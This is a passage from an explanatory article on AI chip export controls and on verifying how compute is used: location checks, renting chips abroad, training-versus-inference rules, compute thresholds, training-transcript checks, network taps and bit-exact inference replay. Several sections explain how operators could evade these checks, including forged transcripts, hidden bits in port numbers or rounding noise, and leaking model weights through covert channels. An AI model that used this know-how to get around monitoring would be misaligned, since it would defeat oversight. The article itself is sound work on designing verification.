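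Smugglers have some ways to evade location checks. Avellar and Grunewald mention private high-speed cables, which can make a chip look closer than it is. This should fool only estimates that assume ordinary internet speeds, not those based on the speed of light, which no cable can exceed. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the response times. The easiest evasion is not to answer, and a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse can't answer anyway. The regulator then knows which chips haven't answered and which buyers to visit, but not where the chips are.

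The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. The two groups disagree about another method, which is to order owners to mail randomly chosen chips to an inspector within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective, while CSET thinks it is not secure enough.

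Nvidia is developing a tool of this kind, which measures delays between its chips and servers that Nvidia runs. The tool will reportedly be available first on Blackwell chips. But it is optional, so smugglers presumably won't use it.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. This could mean timing checks, but the department could also choose periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the objection seems right given the dummy servers.

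The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says people at Nvidia told him privately that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. As of 9 December 2026, the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress looked set to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

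### Did the controls slow China down?

Nobody can observe what China would be like without the controls, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is China's shortage of chips. At the end of 2025, all of China had an estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips plus 1.12 million from other sources), while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

Chinese developers also go to a lot of trouble to get American chips, which suggests that they can't easily do without them. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers are owned by a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online alcohol seller, according to the same documents. Moonshot disputes the documents. In November 2026 researchers found signs of Blackwell chips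 in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect legal H200 sales to ease a shortage that has held back the training of leading Chinese models.

The shortage's effect on capability is harder to determine. Astral Codex Ten predicts that freely downloadable models, most of them Chinese, will match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months if trends hold. The controls may have caused some of that lag, but so could differences in money, talent and data.

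Critics argue that the controls created customers for China's own chipmakers. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41%. These figures don't by themselves show that Chinese chipmakers increased production, because blocking Nvidia's sales would raise their market share even if they made no more chips.

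Still, the chip controls raise demand for Chinese chips, because a Chinese developer that can't rely on Nvidia has an obvious reason to buy from Huawei despite the considerable problems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years. Separate US controls on chipmaking machines also limit the supply of Chinese chips because, according to the same paper, they make it expensive for China to manufacture on a large scale.

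If the controls did speed up Chinese chipmaking, lifting them may not slow it down again. Tang and Tran see no sign that the H200 sales have changed China's push for its own chips, and the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest the same.

### Renting what you may not buy

A Chinese company that can't import a Blackwell chip can usually rent one in Malaysia, sending its data and code over the internet and getting the results back the same way. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company has its headquarters in China.

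The best-known example is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for about $4.6 billion. It put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That many chips would have been nearly three times the default three-year allowance for one country under the Diffusion Rule.

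US officials suspect some of the chips went to China as well. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026; AP, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

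Renting chips may soon matter more than smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign chips is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

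Location verification can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's replies to a landmark server would look the same in either case. Even if all of Megaspeed's chips were at their documented locations, Alibaba could still be using all of them.

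A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The House's final defence bill leaves it out but includes three other export-control bills: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Reuters also reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules.

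A ban on renting would still depend on who rents the chips, not on what they compute. Enforcing it would mean finding out who controls shell companies, much as banks do. If the government wanted to let Chinese firms rent chips to run a shop's chatbot but not to train a leading model, it would need to know what the chips were being used for. Avellar and Grunewald's ratings suggest how much harder that is. They rate three ways of checking a chip's location as highly effective. They list two ways of checking its use: auditing how much capacity cloud companies give each customer, which they rate as medium, and comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, which they rate as low.

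## What a rule on use has to define

A rule that lets Chinese firms rent chips for a shop's chatbot but not for a leading model has to define the difference between those uses. Officials restricting chip sales can define a chip by a measurable property, such as a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, but officials restricting use have to describe a computation, and any computation can be described in several ways.

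### Five descriptions of the same work

Suppose the 30,000 H100s from the earlier example are busy one afternoon. All of these statements about them could be true:

| Level | Statement | What an outsider needs in order to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The chips are multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers | Readings from the chips |
| Kind of work | They are training a model | Readings over a longer time, or the code |
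| Model | It is a new model with a trillion weights | The code and the weights |
| Size of the run | The run has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP so far | Records of every chip that has worked on it |
| Purpose | The developer wants the model to automate AI research | The developer's plans |

The arithmetic is the easiest thing to observe. An H100 already has counters for its FLOP, memory accesses and power use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But a weather simulation also consists of multiplications and additions, so the arithmetic hardly matters to a regulator.

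Governments mostly worry about purpose and consequences, such as whether somebody will use a model to design a weapon. No instrument can detect what people plan to do with a model, and their plans can change. A company might train a model to find security flaws in order to fix them, then sell the model to people who want to exploit such flaws.

Each level is harder to observe than the last because it depends on more things outside the chip. To identify the model, a verifier needs a file the developer guards closely, and to know the size of the run, months of records, perhaps from several data centres.

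The order isn't strict, though. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 H100s can do about 10^24 FLOP a day, so an inspector who knows only that the chips were installed last month can rule out a completed run of 10^26 FLOP on that cluster.

One way around the difficulty is to translate a purpose into something measurable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) does this for a range of policy goals. For example, a limit on military AI could become a limit on how much weapons data goes into training. The paper acknowledges that this might miss a lot, since a small model is often enough for a narrow military task. It also treats the quality of such rules as an unsolved problem. Even if a verifier proved that a developer had kept to the limit, it could still be unclear whether the limit made the world safer.

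### Where training shades into inference

Some proposed treaties would restrict large training runs and allow inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that this requires a way to tell the two apart. They differ physically, because training needs a backward pass and inference doesn't, but modern AI development includes a lot of work that is hard to classify as either.

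Fine-tuning, the simplest case, means training a finished model a little more, usually on a small, specialised dataset. It has a backward pass, so it is plainly training, but it can take very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or three hours on one H100. A ban on large runs would therefore let somebody strip out a model's safety training for $200. A ban on all training would prevent that, but it would also stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own records.

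Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Developers use it after the first and usually longest stage of training, called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. A typical round goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a programming task, and writes many attempts at it, called rollouts.
2. A grader scores the attempts, for instance by running the code.
3. The chips update the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

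Writing the attempts is inference. If the chips learn from each attempt once, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it takes about 6, so a quarter of the FLOP goes on inference. The share of chip time can be much higher, because chips usually generate text at low utilisation. With 5% utilisation for generating and 40% for learning, generating would take 73% of the time. (These percentages are only illustrative, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because so much of it is inference.)

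A verifier who could see the requests might still recognise rollouts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists several differences between rollouts and serving users. Users' requests arrive unpredictably and usually go to a model that stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the trainer launches a known batch of tasks, often repeats tasks, and keeps changing the model. A verifier who saw only the arithmetic would miss most of these differences.

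*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) distinguishes the computation that discovers better outputs from the computation that learns from them. A developer could also do the two in separate data centres, and the one generating outputs would look as though it were only running a model.

This matters more as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 model had used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, but that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Tenfold every five months is about 250-fold a year, a rate that can't have lasted long. Epoch AI expected that reasoning training might soon take up most of the compute used to train leading models.

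Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training another model or a later version of itself. Producing it takes only forward passes, and whether that computation counts as part of training depends on what someone later does with the text. The same is true of ordinary conversations with customers. When a customer closes a chat, the company may not have decided yet whether to train on it. If it hasn't, even the company can't say whether the computation was part of training.

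In distillation, one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the 30,000 H100s could have produced all of them in under 40 minutes. A verifier watching only the chips that ran Claude would have had no reason to object, because those chips were running inference for a customer. The training happened afterward, at another company in another country.

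A rule that covers only training would miss some gains in capability, even if it separated training from inference perfectly. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute on each one, with no new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls today's compute governance "a governance of training" and argues for rules on inference too, because developers sometimes spend as much on this kind of inference as on a small training run.

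### How companies divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, and the available figures use broad categories. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

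Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, account for a small part of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. The figures don't separate out reinforcement learning, synthetic data or distillation.

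A rule on final training runs would have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. Most of the rest also helped to make better models.

### Asking what the work is for

Some recent proposals try to directly regulate what compute is used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to "capabilities R&D", meaning work that makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year.

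Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a verifier would need to know a lot about each job to judge its purpose. The company would log who ran every job, on which chips and when, which model and data it used, and whether the output fed into later training. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Larsen and Dean count rollouts, evaluations and the company's own coding agents as internal inference, which they then split by whether the work advances capabilities.

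Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundaries of capabilities work are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. An experiment that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, and they would count any work with both effects as capabilities work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let some capabilities work go uncounted. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company would have no reason to shift chips to safety research.

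A company can produce such figures about itself. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic has also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). That seems right for total compute, since outsiders can count chips, but it is much less clear for the 6%, which depends on what Anthropic's staff consider safety work. Outside evaluators would need the company's internal data to check such a number, and Anthropic plans to give them access to it, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

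### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly set thresholds in FLOP to avoid judging purpose. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order with the 10^26 threshold, in January 2025. California's governor had by then vetoed SB 1047, a bill that also used a compute threshold, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts. A later California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does after the original run.

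The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which the 30,000 H100s would reach in under ten days. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", so its developer has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total. This is very hard to check by observation, because somebody has to separate the inference that produced training data from all other inference.

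A regulator using a compute threshold doesn't need to ask why anyone is training a model. Two training runs of the same size get the same treatment, whether the developer is building a model to tutor students or one to design weapons. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the threshold as a first filter, after which regulators can test the model itself. Those tests can clear large but harmless models, but the filter misses small, dangerous ones because they fall below the threshold and nobody tests them.

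A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered, but it wouldn't address Epoch AI's warning that the sum of pre-training and reinforcement learning compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do if reinforcement learning adds more capability per FLOP.

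Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, unlike a limit on FLOP. But as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and keep improving the model with more reinforcement learning.

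All these laws rely on what developers report about themselves, so governments have begun to regulate use without monitoring it. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether a developer's figure was accurate or whether the developer had disclosed every run. California's law also relies on the developer's own count.

### Forbidden programs and permitted programs

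The rule can also be written as a list of programs. A list of forbidden programs lets operators run anything else, but the verifier has to recognise a forbidden program however it is disguised. With a list of permitted programs, the verifier only has to check that the program on the chips is on the list, but operators can't run anything else.

Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can always tell what a program will do, explains why a list of forbidden programs is so much harder to enforce. The proof is short:

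1. Suppose somebody had a checker that could say, for any program, whether it would ever train a forbidden model.
2. Take a harmless program P that may finish or may run forever.
3. Write a new program that runs P until it finishes and then trains the forbidden model.
4. The new program trains the model only if P finishes, so the checker's answer also settles whether P finishes.
5. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can settle this for every program. So the checker can't exist.

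Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version for the actions programs perform. This version is closer to what a regulator needs, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result. The same barrier applies to ordinary questions, such as whether an AI agent will stay within its refund limit, an example from *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026).

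Programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps are an exception, because a verifier can run them and see what they do. This doesn't help much with AI training, because checking a run of 10^26 FLOP this way would take 2.9 million chip-days and leave the verifier with the forbidden model.

A permitted list gets around the theorem because the verifier doesn't have to be right about every program. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) presents a choice between restricting which programs may run and accepting that nobody can always tell what they will do. With a permitted list, the operator declares and explains a program in advance, and the verifier reviews that one program. If the verifier can't tell what the program does, the verifier rejects it. If the program is approved, the verifier then compares the running program with the approved copy. This is much easier than working out what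 an unknown program does, although making sure the operator hasn't swapped in something else takes some effort.

But the list has to cover more than the program. If a regulator approved an interpreter for Python, the language most AI researchers use, the operator could run any Python program through it. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code creates the same problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues that, in general, restricting the format of programs doesn't help unless it also limits what they can compute. An approved program for answering customers can also be used to produce synthetic data, so the verifier needs to know where the outputs go.

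### What a permitted list costs researchers

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that any list containing only safe programs will leave some safe programs out, but researchers would first notice the delays caused by review. They change their code constantly, and each change makes a new program that isn't on the list. If a review took two days, a researcher who now tries five versions in an afternoon would need ten days to try them one after another. Novel programs would be the most likely to wait longest or be refused, because reviewers have nothing to compare them with.

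Regulators could reduce the burden by approving a training program once and letting researchers vary its settings within limits. They could also exempt small jobs. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. If runs below 10^23 FLOP were exempt, a researcher could use 1,000 H100s for almost three days without approval.

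But a developer could then reach 10^26 FLOP by stringing together 1,000 exempt runs, each starting from the weights the last one produced. To prevent this, the rule would have to count the FLOP already spent on a set of weights toward every later run that starts from them. Distillation would still get around the rule, because the new model learns from the old model's text and doesn't start from its weights.

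A list of permitted programs would be easiest to maintain in a cluster that only serves customers, where the same program may run for weeks. At Anthropic, serving customers accounted for less than a third of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to research, where programs change daily and where a government worried about new models has the most reason to monitor use.

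## Checking the work an operator declares

A regulator who keeps a list of permitted programs still has to check that the chips are running an approved one. The obvious way is to rerun the declared computation and compare the results. But rerunning all of it would take as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier can repeat only a small sample and has to keep the operator from rigging that sample.

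Most proposals assume that the operator is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that would like to cheat but will do so only if detection is unlikely. Examples include a company that could lose its licence and a country that wants to stay in a treaty while breaking it. To deter such an operator, the verifier only needs to catch enough violations that cheating isn't worth the risk.

### Snapshots and transcripts

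Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how to check training runs this way. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme goes like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy holds only a slice of the weights.
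2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores the hash where the operator can't alter it.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
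4. An inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and reads out the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
5. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, repeats the training steps in between, and checks that the result is close to the later one.

Like inspections, the snapshots have to be unpredictable, or the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

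To hide a forbidden run, the developer would need a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit thinks forging one is probably very hard but has no proof. One easy forgery would be to claim that the weights are the random numbers training started from. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from numbers that a public formula generates from a short code, so that the verifier can regenerate them. This also stops a developer from passing off one long run as many short ones.

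The verifier would re-run the work on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster would take in the developer's data and weights and output only the result of the check.

Shavit left some large problems unsolved. The firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, so the operator would have to exempt some chips from the logging. Many chips in use in 2023 also lacked the security features the scheme needs.

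### Forging a transcript

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested the transcript checks on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and then tried to forge the transcript.

Their least compute-intensive test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. This advantage fades as training continues, so the verifier can give each checkpoint a sample of the text that supposedly came just before it and check for the advantage. This takes only forward passes. With 1% of the text, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run, or about 38,000 H100-days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

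The test exposed a transcript that joined two runs, and another with invented checkpoints that were averages of real ones. It didn't expose a developer who trained on extra, undeclared text, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Re-running the affected part of the training did reveal the extra text, even when it was only 5% of the data in that part. But the verifier has to pick the right part to re-run, and Choi and colleagues concede that a developer who adds a modest amount of data in a few places would escape detection.

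The scheme also requires the developer to have all the training data before training starts. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to set the order of the training data, so changing one document would change the entire order. The scheme therefore doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates rollouts during training, and this limitation matters more now than it did in 2023.

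### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction f of an operator's records are false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest record. The chance that all n do so is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false record. If a fraction f of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3 ÷ f checks for the same chance.

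| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million if the same fraction is false.

Shavit used similar reasoning to work out how many chips to inspect. A company with 100,000 H100s that secretly spent a year on a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would need only about 4,000 of the chips, or 4%, running at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used for the run has a 95% chance of saving one in any given month. About 3.8% of the company's chips would then hold evidence, and inspecting five a month, or 60 over the year, would give a 90% chance of finding some. A run the size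 of GPT-3's could fit on ten of the chips, and the same chance of finding it would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

The same contrast holds for records of work. At 40% utilisation, the 220,000 chips of Colossus 1 can do about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If the owner trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and reported the work as answering customers, about 3.6% of the year's work would be misreported. Assuming that each record covers the same amount of computation, about 80 checks would probably expose this. But the three-hour fine-tuning job from the previous section would be less than two billionths of the year's work, and finding it would take about two billion checks.

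The formula only works if the operator has to commit to the records before learning which ones the verifier will check. It also assumes that a false record always fails its check. If half of false records pass, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Sampling also can't find work that the operator left out of the records.

### Watching the cables

Shavit's scheme depends on chips recording their own activity accurately. That may be good enough between a company and its own government. In a treaty between the United States and China, however, China would have to trust records made by an American company's chips, and the United States would have to trust that nobody in China had tampered with them.

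*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) considers this close to hopeless. Naci Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, notes that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries can both trust. They have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One known kind of sabotage changes only the trace elements in a chip's silicon, which makes it very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

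Cankaya instead proposes leaving the AI chips as they are and recording what goes in and out of them. The operator divides the data centre into pods of a few hundred chips. A cable connects each pod to the outside, and a network tap on the cable copies the passing traffic. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. These hashes, called hash commitments, reveal nothing about the traffic but stop the operator from changing the record later.

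The operator has good reason to distrust the tap, because it handles secrets and belongs to the verifier. So the tap's outgoing cable passes through a splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together so that the light divides between them. The operator gets an exact copy of what the tap sends, computes the same hashes independently and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The splitter contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

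The verifier worries instead that the operator will smuggle out the results of secret work in ordinary-looking traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of port numbers. Every internet connection carries a port number, which the computer that opens the connection can choose fairly freely. The computer can send one hidden bit per connection by choosing either 5000 or 5001, which comes to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

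They therefore designed a gateway that overwrites such numbers with random ones. If one side alone supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message too.

Even the hashes can leak information if each one covers too little text. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible token and find the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could break hashes of up to about seven tokens of meaningful text within a month, and they suggest that each hash cover at least ten.

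### One request, from server to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a week of meals, and the data centre has the equipment in Cankaya's system overview.

The request and the answer both travel over the tapped cable. The tap doesn't separate this conversation from the rest of the traffic. It splits the stream into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends off the hashes, and both sides record when each hash arrives. The operator stores the traffic and adds an entry to a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job. For example, an entry might list hashes 5,001 to 5,040 as a chatbot's answer.

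Nothing more happens to most requests. But suppose a week later the verifier draws a random sample that includes hash 5,017. The verifier sends this number over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room has no other connection to the outside and holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The operator has to supply the stored traffic behind hash 5,017, and each set of computers hashes it again. If anyone has changed a word of the meal plan, the new hash won't match the old one.

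Next, the computers reassemble the conversation and run the same request through the model that supposedly answered it. They can run the heavy arithmetic on ordinary AI chips that neither side fully trusts. These chips receive the request but not the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

If the answers match, the computers apply the agreed rules. They might check that the model is on the permitted list, that the job really was inference, and that the user wasn't asking for help with something forbidden. Looking up a model on a list is easy. Cankaya suggests using an AI inspector to judge what a conversation was about.

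Finally, the computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short message leaves the room through another splitter, so both sides see the same message. When there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about, so nobody outside the room learns what the user wrote.

These checks are easier for inference than for training. Answers to users pass through the pod's outer cable, but in training the important traffic runs between the chips. The verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its internal cables, which carry far too much data to record in full. Sampling a few cables at random might work, but Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is still unclear whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter divides it. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on testing finished models until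 the methods for training are ready.

### When the same computation gives a different answer

Re-running a computation is a good test only if an honest operator passes it. AI chips often seem to give slightly different results for the same work, because they round numbers after each step. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A large model does billions of such additions, and their order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

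The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in software that turns text into lists of numbers. Changing the number of texts in a batch shifted the results by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 with 16-bit arithmetic on a graphics chip. With one 8-bit method, the shift reached 0.03.

If a verifier accepts small differences, as Shavit's scheme does, an operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available for hidden messages even with a good statistical test. At that rate, 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transmit the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model in less than five days.

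In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the proposed solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya ran the same requests repeatedly on several kinds of Nvidia chip, using standard software, and got identical results down to the last bit as long as the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models whose software let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished. To reproduce an answer, the verifier needs to know:

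- the model of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the operator divided the model among the chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- how many requests the chips were processing together at each step.

Only the last of these keeps changing while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The verifier can use different chips from the operator's. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. In one test on a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared. The program doesn't yet cover the "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Most leading models use this design, and Cankaya expects the same method to work for it.

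Exact rounding can also expose cheating. If an operator slips a secret job into a batch of declared ones, the larger batch often changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the declared answers. But in Cankaya's tests, this effect disappeared when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. An operator can also use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, as DeepSeek does. Such software makes answers easier to reproduce but removes the trace of the extra job, so a regulator might have to forbid it.

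A commenter on the system overview objected that exact repetition requires all the data centre's software to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that such predictability is already normal for inference, and the commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya's experiments don't cover training, where the backward pass more often adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Predictable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek has reported using them, but nobody has yet shown that an outsider can reproduce a large training run bit for bit.

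### Storage and computing power

Storing the traffic is cheap compared with buying the chips. Cankaya and colleagues considered 100,000 chips that together generate 200 million tokens a second and send each token in a separate 200-byte message. This very wasteful method would fill about 1,260 petabytes in a year, and hard drives for that much data would cost around €22.5 million. At $34,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion, so the drives would add less than 1%. Sending several tokens together and compressing the records could cut the volume by orders of magnitude.

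Re-running sampled requests is cheap too. Cankaya's example is a daily check of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token:

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 could do this in under three hours, with a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of the records were false. Imitating the rounding on ordinary processors is slower. Cankaya estimates that the check would keep about three top-end processors busy all day, not counting the imitation, which probably multiplies the number by at least ten. For a much more demanding case of 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, the total would be nearly 3,000 processors.

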